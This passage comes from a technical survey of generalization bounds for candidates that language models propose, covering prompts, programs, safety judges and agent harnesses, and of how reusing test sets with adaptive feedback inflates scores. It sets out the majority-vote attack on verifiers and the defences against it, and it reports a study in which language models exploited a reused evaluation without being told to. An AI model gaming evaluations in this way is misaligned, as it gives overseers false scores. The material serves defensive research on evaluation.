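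### Prompts for image classifiers

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors. To build a classifier, someone writes one text per class, and CLIP picks the class whose text best matches the image. Each candidate is a full set of these texts.

The search imitates "an overeager prompt engineer". It extends one class's prompt at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary and keeping the one that gives the highest training accuracy. The prior was LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The table gives the results at 99% confidence. The ImageNet prompts were written by hand, and the others came from the search.

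| Images | Training error | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | vacuous | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 per class | 15.6% | 36.7% | vacuous | 63.7% |

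The ImageNet bound is within about 6 percentage points of the test error, whereas Zhou and colleagues' compressed network had a bound of 96.5%. However, the complexity term in Zhou and colleagues' bound covers the whole network, while the one here covers only the prompts and excludes everything CLIP learned beforehand.

On CIFAR-10, ten texts of ten tokens each have a combined negative log probability of 1,081 nats under the uniform prior. With 50,000 training images, the bound that uses the language model as the prior implies about 140 nats, or 14 per class. That is surprisingly little for strings that a search picked for accuracy, since a single token contributes 10.8 nats under the uniform prior. With only 200 images, the same 140 nats raise the bound to 63%.

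The classifier with the lower bound is not always the more accurate one. With 20 images per class, an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a test error of 3.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for the prompts. The linear classifier's bound was 259%, because its continuous weights took many bits to describe.

The prompts also had little capacity to memorize. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, training and test accuracy fell together.

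### Prompts tuned on a few hundred examples

People often tune prompts on a few hundred examples or fewer, and with so few examples even a penalty of 140 nats is large. Madras and colleagues reduced the penalty by placing introductory texts before their prompts. With no introduction, the penalty for the question "Does this input contain hate speech?" was 39.6 nats. After a short text saying that what followed was a prompt for detecting hate speech, it was 26.9 nats, which means that the model gave the question about 300,000 times as high a probability.

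The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash and an automatic optimizer that repeatedly edits a prompt in response to its errors. When the optimizer minimized the bound, it produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17.4 nats. When it maximized accuracy alone, it produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics, which had a penalty of 83.3 nats. The long prompt had a lower error than the short one on the training examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher error on the test set (14.1% against 11.2%). The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty improves the prompts themselves.

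The paper's 47% bound for the short prompt, from 160 examples at 90% confidence, seems to be miscalculated. The printed formula gives 61%, and it gives 47% only if we leave out a factor of 2 in the last term. However, the Seeger–Maurer form gives 37% for the same numbers, so 47% is still a valid bound if the prior is independent of the sample.

### Programs proposed by a language model

A language model can also decide which candidates to test, and the verifier's bound can then depend on the number of candidates instead of their probabilities. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tried this on 13 tasks with a hidden yes-or-no rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample.) For each task, they drew 200 labeled examples and showed 100 to a language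 model, which wrote up to five Python programs. They kept the program with the fewest errors on the other 100 examples and measured its accuracy on 10,000 new ones.

The model never saw the validation examples or any scores on them, so the five programs count as a fixed list. With δ = 0.05, a program that gets all 100 validation examples right has a true risk of at most 4.5%, however long it is. A penalty for length would be far larger than the penalty for choosing among five programs. For a compact program that computes the parity of ten hidden bits, Singhal and colleagues calculate a length-based error bound of 0.5% with 100,000 examples. This corresponds to a penalty of roughly 500 nats, which would make the bound vacuous with 200 examples.

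The results depended heavily on the proposer. GPT-5-Thinking, with tools for running code, reached 100% test accuracy on ten of the 13 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools did so on eight. GPT-5-Thinking without tools and three open models of 30 to 33 billion parameters did so on at most one. The tools let a model try many ideas on the 100 examples it was shown. This extra search adds nothing to the penalty because it cannot use the validation examples.

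Familiar rules were easier to find. The best model's accuracy fell from 100% on primality to 80.6% when the rule was whether the number plus 47 is prime. No model did better than chance when the label depended on the output of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, even though a program for that rule would be short.

### Judges that differ slightly from a fixed model

Lamb and colleagues measure complexity the same way for safety judges. They fix the base model before looking at the sample, so only a small trained adjustment counts toward the bound's complexity term. Likewise, the bits needed to describe a prompt would count only if the prompt were chosen using the sample.

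The experiments tested five base models on four benchmarks and used the same examples for training and for the bound. The ranges below are across the five models, using the most compact type of adjustment and δ = 0.05.

| Benchmark | Examples | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
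| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

LoRA, the standard method of making such adjustments, usually had lower test errors, but all its bounds were vacuous. On BeaverTails, its adjustments took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe.

Lamb and colleagues trained several versions of each judge, with different sizes and levels of rounding, and reported the one with the best bound. Choosing among K versions after seeing the sample adds log₂ K bits, rounded up, to the description length. They compared at most 22 versions of each type, which adds 5 bits, and a thousand versions would add 10. Apart from the rounding, this is again the Bonferroni correction.

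### Paying by probability or by number

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) correct only for the number of prompts tested. They want a system prompt that makes a language model block attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. They generate 20 prompts by running a prompt optimizer on 20 random resamples of the training data. They then test all 20 on separate examples, dividing δ = 0.10 equally so that each prompt gets 0.005. Among the prompts certified to have a missed-attack rate below a target, they choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

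The correction matters most when attacks are scarce. One of their data sets, Deepset, has 149 attacks for certification. With a target of 10%, a single prompt chosen in advance could miss up to nine of them and still pass, but if 20 prompts are tested, each can miss at most five. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the input, they tried two judge models, two data sets and three targets. In four of these 12 combinations, no prompt passed. In the other eight, the chosen prompt's missed-attack rate on test data was below the target.

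With 20 candidate prompts, a penalty based on their number is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, even if each prompt is a page long. But the optimizer must not use the certification examples, which made up 60% of the data here. A penalty based on a prompt's probability allows every example to be used for both optimization and certification.

We can calculate how much data the verifier would have to set aside for the two methods to give the same margin. If one prompt costs C nats on the full data set, testing N prompts on a held-out share f gives an equal Hoeffding margin when

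f = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (C + ln(1/δ)).

With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the union bound is tighter than the Occam bound when the share of examples set aside exceeds 29% for the 17.4-nat hate speech prompt, or about 4% for the 140-nat CIFAR-10 prompts. In experiments by Lamb and colleagues, an ordinary bound from held-out data likewise became tighter than theirs once they set aside about 10% of the examples on the two smallest benchmarks, or 1% on Aegis.

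Holding out data leaves less for the search, but prompt searches may not need much. Akinwande and colleagues found that searching with 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images raised the error by less than 2 points. So a verifier that can keep some data from the proposer should usually do so and use a bound whose penalty depends on the number of candidates tested. A penalty based on each candidate's probability under the language model is useful when the proposer has already seen all the data, or when there is too little to divide. Computing this penalty requires access to token probabilities, which, as Jawad and colleagues note, many hosted models do not provide.

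### Whether a stronger model lowers the penalty

A better model should give good proposals a higher probability, which reduces the penalty in the bound. Suppose the penalty is the natural log of the number of proposals tried, and each proposal is good with probability p. Under the formula in Singhal and colleagues, a 97.5% chance of at least one good proposal takes 368 tries if p is 1%, but only six if p is 50%. The penalty falls from 5.9 nats to 1.8. If the validation test uses the remaining 2.5% of the error allowance, a perfect score on 100 examples gives an error bound of 5.3% with six tries, compared with 9.2% with 368.

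The Occam and union bounds give similar penalties here. Finding a text of probability p by sampling takes a few times 1/p tries, so the union bound's penalty, the log of the number of tries, is only slightly larger than the Occam penalty of −ln p. It can be smaller if many different texts would work equally well, because sampling then finds one of them sooner.

The experiments only partly support the argument. Stronger proposers found many more of the hidden rules with the same limit of five programs, and a relevant introduction made good prompts much more probable under the prior. The size of a judge's base model mattered less. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model to the 8-billion-parameter one lowered the bound only from 36.7% to 36.0% on Egida and from 17.4% to 16.9% on BeaverTails. None of these studies compared a weaker and a stronger language model as priors for the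 same prompts, which would be the most direct test.

If the verifier keeps an old model as the prior, a stronger proposer may find excellent programs to which the old model assigns very low probability, which increases the complexity penalty in the bound. To get the full benefit of the stronger model, the verifier must also use it as the prior, and the model must be independent of the sample.

### When the model has seen the test

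The earlier table of answers to 2,000 yes-or-no test questions has a negative log probability of about 1,386 nats under a language model that has never seen the answers. Even with a perfect score, the bound then guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. If the test was in the model's training data and the model predicts each answer with probability 0.99, the negative log probability falls to 20 nats and the formula gives an error bound of 1.1%, although the table is still no better than a coin toss on new questions.

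If the language model was trained on the sample, the prior depends on the sample and the proof fails. This is the same mistake as choosing a code after seeing the data, but it is harder to notice because it happened during training.

Contamination can also enter through the model that carries out a prompt. "Answer from the published key" is a short, fluent instruction, so an uncontaminated prior would rightly give it a relatively high probability. But if the model running it has memorized the key, the prompt scores perfectly on the test and fails elsewhere. A bound that uses the number of prompts instead of their prior probabilities has the same problem, because even one prompt written in advance can elicit the memorized answers.

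Lamb and colleagues stress that the base model must be independent of the sample but need not be independent of the distribution the sample comes from. The model may have learned general features of the task, such as what hate speech looks like, or trained on other examples from the same source, as long as it has not trained on the sample itself.

The studies differ in how well they meet this condition:

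- Akinwande and colleagues say openly that contamination could invalidate their bounds. CLIP's training data is not public, so they could not check whether it included their images. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found a relatively small effect.
- Madras and colleagues used a public data set that is older than their Gemini model. They also do not state whether the earlier search behind one of their introductory texts used separate examples. If it did not, the bound for that prior is invalid even if the model itself is clean.
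- Lamb and colleagues used public benchmarks and say only that they are not aware of any in their base models' training data.
- Singhal and colleagues have the strongest case, because they generated their examples at random. No model could have memorized a fresh sample of 100-digit numbers.

A low error on a benchmark's official test set is little reassurance. If the benchmark's training examples were in a model's pretraining data, the test examples from the same public release probably were too, and both scores would look equally good.

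The most reliable safeguard is to fix the model's weights before collecting or generating the sample. The verifier must then use that exact version, since a hosted model may change without notice. Searching the training data for copies of the sample is less reliable, because it can miss paraphrases and translations.

The model that proposes candidates may have been trained on the sample. If the candidates are ordinary programs, a verifier can let the newest model write them and use an older model, trained before the sample existed, to set the complexity penalty. A memorized answer table would then receive its full penalty, because the older model could not have seen the answers. With prompts, this works only if the model that executes them was also trained before the sample existed.

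## Proposers that see earlier test results

A proposer that sees each candidate's score before it writes the next one can learn about the sample without reading any test cases. A penalty based on the number of candidates tested can then be far too small.

### The majority-vote attack

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers come from coin tosses. The same goes for all other questions from this source, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. A proposer that cannot see the answers takes three steps:

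1. It submits 100 classifiers, each with a fixed random answer to every possible question. The verifier returns their scores.
2. It reverses all the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%.
3. It submits a new classifier that takes a majority vote among the resulting 100.

By chance, a random classifier's score on 1,000 questions differs from 50% by 1.3 points on average. After the reversals, every score is at least 50%, so each classifier answers a given test question correctly with probability 51.3%. The majority vote combines these small advantages and gets about 60% of the test questions right, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

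The proposer tested 101 classifiers. With δ = 0.05, the two-sided union bound for a fixed list of 101 gives a margin of 6.4 points, but the last score is 10 points too high. The bound covers only the 100 random classifiers, because the last one depended on the sample.

With k random classifiers and n questions, the attack raises the score by about (1/π)·√(k/n) as long as k is well below n. The union bound's margin grows much more slowly with k, so the increase in score overtakes the margin at about 36 classifiers, whatever the size of the test set.

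Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of the attack that discards low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them. They simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack did not require knowing which labels these were. It strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

For yes-or-no questions, no attack can cause inflation of more than order √(k/n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves a smaller upper bound for questions with m possible answers. Apart from logarithmic factors, the inflation is then at most the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n.

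An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 attributes that are unrelated to the label. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, then classifies cases by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50%.

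### Counting transcripts

We can repair the bound by counting the candidates that the proposer could have submitted. If we fix the proposer's random choices in advance, its next candidate is determined by the transcript, which is the full record of answers it has received from the test data. There are therefore at most as many possible next candidates as possible transcripts.

In the attack, the proposer uses only whether each of the 100 scores was below 50%. If the verifier reveals nothing else, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts. A union bound over the 2¹⁰⁰ resulting classifiers gives a margin of 19 points, which covers the 10-point error.

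The verifier must withhold the rest of the score. An exact score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, and an untrusted proposer might use all of that information. A union bound over the 1,001¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 100 scores gives a margin of 59 points, which is useless for yes-or-no questions.

Dwork and colleagues state the general result. Suppose that, for every fixed transcript, the sample is misleading for the resulting candidate with probability at most p. If N transcripts are possible, the sample is misleading for the candidate actually submitted with probability at most N·p, so the penalty includes ln N. N is the product of the numbers of possible answers in each round, so each round adds the logarithm of its number of possible answers to ln N. The bound does not depend on how the proposer reasons or how many programs it could write.

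*VERSE* (2026) applies this to a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools and tasks. The paper gives the charge per round for different kinds of feedback. With 1,000 validation tasks and δ = 0.05, these charges imply the following margins for a harness proposed after 20 rounds.

| Feedback in each round | Charge per round | Margin after 20 rounds |
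|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Whether the harness improved | 0.7 nats | 9.4 points |
| The number of tasks failed | 6.9 nats | 26.6 points |
| Which tasks changed outcome | up to 1,099 nats | Vacuous |

Listing the changed tasks helps a proposer find errors, but two rounds of this make the bound vacuous. A verifier should draw any detailed feedback from separate data.

The margin is also smaller when one of the possible answers is rare. With 10,000 test cases, 1,000 rounds of "improved" or "not improved" allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ transcripts and give a margin of 18.7 points. If the verifier stops after the tenth "improved", only about 2.7 × 10²³ transcripts remain, and the margin falls to 5.4 points because most of the 1,000 answers then add almost nothing to it.

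Recent work on self-improving agents relies on the same count. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tells the proposer only whether the verifier accepted each change, and divides the error allowance among all possible histories of decisions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts the states that an agent's collection of skills can reach. Only accepted updates change the collection, so this number depends on how many updates the verifier accepts. The method gives the k-th accepted update an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these allowances add up to at most δ however long the run lasts.

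### Max-information

Counting transcripts ignores how much each answer reveals. A very noisy score may have thousands of possible values and still contain almost no information about the sample. To account for this, Dwork and colleagues define the max-information between the sample S and the transcript Y as the smallest k for which

P[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^k · P[S = s]

for every possible sample s and transcript y. In words, seeing the transcript makes no sample more than 2^k times as likely as it was before.

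Suppose a bound fails with probability at most p for each fixed candidate. If the transcript has at most k bits of max-information about the test data, the bound fails with probability at most 2^k·p for a candidate chosen using the transcript. So k bits of max-information add the same penalty as k bits of description length in an Occam bound.

A one-bit answer can have high max-information if it is rare. If a verifier returns "yes" on only one sample in a million, a "yes" makes those samples a million times as likely, which gives about 20 bits of max-information. An approximate version of the definition avoids this problem by ignoring events of total probability β and adding β to the failure probability. With N possible transcripts, the approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β), so counting transcripts is nearly a special case of bounding max-information.

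Both k and β add up over rounds, even if the proposer uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. So a verifier can count possible answers in some rounds, add noise in others, and sum the values of k and β across all rounds.

Mutual information, which measures the average amount revealed, gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose each fixed candidate has a failure probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. One bit of max-information raises this to at most two in a million, while one bit of mutual information allows a failure probability as high as 2.5%. This is because a proposer could learn a great deal on a few samples and nothing on the rest.

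### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy, a definition from research on protecting personal data, can limit max-information. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one test case changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Anything a proposer computes from differentially private answers is also differentially private.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, first proved that this property keeps adaptive testing valid. In terms of max-information, if the test cases are independent, the charge in nats is at most

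ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(2/β)/2).

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.025, this is 2.0 nats, however long the transcript is. With a total failure probability of 5%, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single fixed candidate.

Privacy makes the answers less accurate. One test case can change an average over 10,000 cases by at most 0.01 points, so random noise of about 1 point makes one score private at ε = 0.01. If the verifier answers ten questions, the values of ε add up under simple accounting, so keeping the total at 0.01 requires about 10 points of noise in each answer. Under a looser definition of privacy that allows a small probability of failure, the noise only has to grow roughly as the square root of the number of answers.

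Noise helps against the majority-vote attack because the attack depends on many chance differences of about 1.3 points. If the verifier adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, the proposer often reverses the wrong classifiers, and the inflation falls from 10 points to 3. To get back to 10 points, the proposer needs 1,100 random classifiers instead of 100. In general, noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the number of classifiers needed by 1 + 4nσ². For a given inflation, that number grows in proportion to n without noise, but as n² with a fixed amount of noise.

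Dwork and colleagues proved that noise protects in this way against every proposer, not just this attack. Up to logarithmic factors, a verifier can accurately answer about n² adaptive questions if it adds noise, but only about n if it returns exact averages.

In their Thresholdout algorithm, the proposer computes a score on its own training data, and the verifier compares it with the score on held-out data. If the two are close, the verifier returns the training score, which the proposer already had. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label, this kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the proposer could still find a good classifier.

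However, the simulation used less noise than the proof requires, and the proof's constants are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, 5-point accuracy and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out cases. If the verifier only answers yes or no and stops after ten failures, counting transcripts requires about 11,500. The number of cases required grows more slowly with the noise method, but restricting the verifier's feedback is better for searches of this size.

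### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which have to show scores. The algorithm stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the best score again, and the participant learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than the step.

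The proof counts the possible transcripts. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a step of η allows at most about 1/η improvements. A list of when each improvement happened and what the new score was fully describes a transcript. For k submissions, this list takes about (1/η)·log₂(k/η) bits, which grows only logarithmically with k. A larger step means fewer transcripts but coarser scores. With the best choice of η, the error of the published best score is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

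For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the proof bounds the error at about 16 percentage points after 1,000 submissions and 19 after a million. These bounds are large, but with exact scores, a submitter could recover nearly every test label by submitting a million random classifiers.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically with a significance test. Its scores were off by no more than one would expect for the best of the same number of random guesses. Each new best score makes the next improvement less likely, so the attacker gets useful feedback only about log k times in k submissions. The proof does not cover the significance test, which is a heuristic. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rerun a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions and got almost the same ranking as the original. That competition had little overfitting,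 so the result mainly shows that the Ladder barely changes the ranking in an honest contest.

The scores that the Ladder publishes still reveal some information about the test set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that tests one feature at a time and keeps whichever caused the latest improvement. In a simulation with shuffled labels, all ten features it selected matched the labels by chance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a participant with unlimited accounts can get a score for every submission by using a new account each time. It also calculates that the Ladder's guarantee needs about a million test cases for an error of 1 point. A stricter verifier can report only that there was an improvement, without the new score, as Bertran and colleagues did in experiments on AI research agents.

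### A limit of about n² questions

Adding noise to the answers allows about n² accurate answers, and no efficient method can do much better in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a general limit of about n³ accurate answers for efficient methods. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n², which noise achieves apart from logarithmic factors.

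Both proofs construct a proposer that works out which cases are in the sample:

1. The possible test cases are a large set of numbered points, each with its own secret encryption key. The proposer knows all the keys. The verifier knows only the keys of the points in its sample.
2. Each question assigns a yes or no to every point and asks for the average. The proposer encrypts each value with that point's key, so an efficient verifier can read only the values in its sample and has to base its answer on them.
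3. The pattern of values follows a fingerprinting code. Companies can use such codes to mark copies of a film so that, if several buyers combine their copies, the pirated version still identifies some of them. Here, accurate answers identify points in the sample.
4. Once the proposer knows the sample, it asks a question on which the sample is unrepresentative, and the verifier's answer is badly wrong.

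Hardt and Ullman's proposer finds the points one at a time, using about n² questions for each. Steinke and Ullman's proposer uses a code that adapts to earlier answers, and it finds nearly all of the points with about n² questions in total.

The theorem assumes that secure encryption exists, that the verifier runs in reasonable time, and that there are too many possible test cases to list. If each case has on the order of n² yes-or-no attributes, the limit holds even for a verifier with unlimited computing power. For smaller sets of possible cases, Dwork and colleagues give a method that answers exponentially many questions, but it is too slow to use.

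### A powerful proposer or a hostile one

The proposer in these proofs knows the exact distribution of test cases, including all the secret keys. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone with this knowledge would have little reason to ask about a finite sample. They consider a "balanced" adversary made up of two parties, one that chooses the distribution and another that asks the questions without inside information.

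The limit of about n² still holds under the stronger assumption that public-key encryption exists. Every test case now contains the same public key, which the questioner can learn by asking for one bit at a time. It can then encrypt a value for any point without knowing that point's secret key. The questioner therefore needs no advance knowledge, but someone must still have put keys into the data, and an ordinary set of customer questions or programming tasks contains none.

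*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proposer with unlimited computing power can force a verifier that uses no randomness into an error above 10 points within about n·log n questions. The proposer lists every sample consistent with the answers so far and simulates the verifier on each. It then picks a question for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the list. Rounding the scores cannot prevent this attack, because rounding is not random. Against a proposer with limited computing power, pseudorandom noise derived from the sample restores the limit of about n² questions. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues obtained the final version of the proof using ChatGPT (Astra 6).

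In these theorems, the proposer chooses its questions to make the verifier wrong. The majority-vote attack doesn't require that intent, encryption or knowledge of the distribution. It takes little computing power, and it is useful to a proposer that aims only for a high score. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier language models writing programs in a search loop exploited a reused evaluation even though no prompt framed the task as an attack. So a capable proposer that optimizes hard is dangerous enough when it sees exact scores, and only the attacks on well-protected verifiers seem to require a hostile one.

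The n² limit also applies only to a verifier that must give an accurate estimate for every question. The Ladder avoids it by estimating only the best score so far, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects reveals even less.

### Proposers with limited memory

Most people who reuse a test set are not trying to extract its contents. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) look for realistic restrictions on a proposer that give better bounds. In their model, the proposer has an internal state, which it updates after each answer and uses to choose the next question.

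A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets. If two such analysts have different states and get the same answer, the difference between their states is multiplied by at most λ, where λ < 1. For example, if λ = 0.9 and the state has a precision of one part in a million, the proof needs to count only about the last 150 answers. The number of relevant transcripts then stops growing, and the error grows only as √(log k) for k questions, as it does for a fixed list.

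A "conservative" analyst gives less and less weight to new answers. Gradient descent behaves this way if its steps shrink over time, which may help explain why it overfits less than the worst-case bounds suggest.

These restrictions can easily fail. Zrnic and Hardt show that limiting the proposer's view to its last few questions and answers does not help, because the proposer can encode older results in its new questions. If the state can have unlimited precision, even a progressive analyst can store the entire transcript in ever smaller digits and overfit as badly as any other analyst. A language model that keeps all its earlier results in its context window has access to them without any such encoding.

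A verifier could rely on these bounds if it ran a known algorithm itself, such as gradient descent. It cannot check that an untrusted proposer retains little of the information it receives, but it can control what its own answers reveal to the proposer.

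## How many bits the results of long searches need

If a verifier returns exact scores, a proposer could use them to extract the test answers. Allowing for this can make a bound vacuous even if the proposer did not do so. But an Occam bound can still give a useful guarantee if a long search ends with a candidate that has a short description. How much this helps depends on how many bits it takes to describe the results of real searches.

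### Benchmarks reused for years

Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, and that most of them tested models on its 50,000 validation images. In the worst case, this much reuse could have made the scores worthless.

To test whether reusing test sets had inflated reported accuracy, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, closely following the original procedures. Error rates rose by as much as 10 to 15 points. However, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. The newest models lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop, because their designers had the most old results to learn from.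 Arora and Zhang add that accuracy fell by a comparable amount for models older than ImageNet. The new images were probably just slightly harder.

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because participants see their scores on a public test set during the competition, but the final ranking uses a separate set from the same source. In 2019 Roelofs and others compared scores on the two sets in more than a hundred competitions and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Mania and colleagues mention a similar finding for a new test set for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

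Similar models and researchers with short memories may both be part of the explanation. Arora and Zhang doubt that anyone could test the memory explanation, and they object that the calculation based on similarity assumes that models err independently on hard images. They propose instead that successful models can be described in few bits.

### A referee who slept through the benchmark

ResNet-152, an image classifier, has about 60 million weights. A penalty for describing them all would make any bound from 50,000 images vacuous. But the weights start out random, and training adjusts them using only the training images, so information about the validation images can enter only through the recipe (the network's design and the training method).

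The length of the recipe depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who is "informed", knowing everything anyone knew when the test set was created, and "unbiased", knowing nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the fewest bits this referee needs to reproduce the model's result. The referee trains the network from new random weights, and the recipe must work for most choices of those weights.

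For example, the referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum was a familiar technique before ImageNet existed. The recipe has to include a full description of Batch Normalization rather than just name it, since researchers invented it later and may have adopted it because it raised scores on popular test sets.

The referee does the same job as the code in an Occam bound. Since the referee has no information about the test set, someone could even draw the test set after the referee had read the recipe. If the recipe takes L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk is at most the number p that solves

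p = R̂(h) + √( 2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (L + log₂(C/δ)) / n ),

where C is an upper limit on L. The factor p(1 − p) makes the bound tighter when errors are rare.

ResNet-152 has a measured error of 4.49%, where an error means the right category is not among the model's five best guesses. Arora and Zhang wrote a recipe for it and counted the bits in four ways, with C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Counting of English text | Methods from AlexNet | Length | Bound on true error |
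|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | Known to the referee | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| 10 bits per word | Known to the referee | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| 1 bit per character | Explained in the recipe | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| 10 bits per word | Explained in the recipe | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

ResNet-152 inherited some of its methods from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 data and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so Arora and Zhang think the referee may be entitled to know the inherited methods.

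These bounds are far below the 96.5% that Zhou and colleagues obtained for a compressed ImageNet network, although that figure is for a stricter error measure, which allows only one guess. The main difference is that they used the training images as their sample, so their penalty had to cover the weights. When the validation images are the sample, the penalty has to cover only the recipe that produces the weights.

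The bit counts are the weak point. The referee is hypothetical, so Arora and Zhang had to judge what the referee would understand. Their rate of 1 bit per character is about what good language models achieve on Wikipedia, and a dense technical recipe might need more. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise counts, since doubling the longest estimate to 2,064 bits would raise the bound only to 12.4%.

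### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

AI research agents make it possible to replace the imaginary referee with a real reader, because a fresh agent remembers nothing of an earlier agent's work. Bertran and colleagues used three agents, all running on Claude Opus:

1. An explorer repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and sees its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. Each new best score is a checkpoint.
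2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy behind a checkpoint in at most 32 tokens.
3. A reproducer receives this prompt and the training data, and builds a model. It has no access to the explorer's code, its records or the validation data.

The eight data sets covered tasks from census records and image classification to language modeling. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the reproducer's validation result was better than the explorer's or at most 5% worse in relative terms. Of the other three checkpoints, two were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Prompts of 64 tokens met the 5% standard equally often.

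The prompts contained the important information. On the six data sets where Bertran and colleagues tried an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modeling run where the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, performance held up with a 16-token prompt but fell sharply with an 8-token prompt, which left out the batch size and some details of the network.

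The theorem behind this experiment covers only the reproducer's model. That model depends on the validation data only through the prompt, so the union bound over all prompts of up to 32 tokens applies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the margin is 19.6 points for 5,000 validation cases and 6.2 points for 50,000. A company that wants the guarantee would have to deploy the reproducer's model.

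This theorem gives no guarantee for the explorer's own model, and the 38 successes are only evidence that its strategy was simple. That evidence is fairly coarse, because a reproducer can pass with a relative gap of 5%, which is 4.7 points for a classifier with 94% accuracy. More direct support comes from holdout data that no agent saw. The explorer's results on this data stayed close to its validation results on all eight data sets.

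The reproducer also has more information than Arora and Zhang's referee. It can interpret a brief mention of a recent optimizer or network design, even if researchers adopted that method because of its results on the same benchmark. An unbiased referee would need a longer explanation. The model may also have seen validation examples during its own training. Bertran and colleagues cite the explorer's gradual improvement and the failure of very short prompts as evidence against this, but acknowledge that it is not conclusive.

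### One bit per submission

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a variant of the Ladder to limit the explorer's feedback after each submission to whether the new model beat the best one so far. Counting transcripts then gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models.

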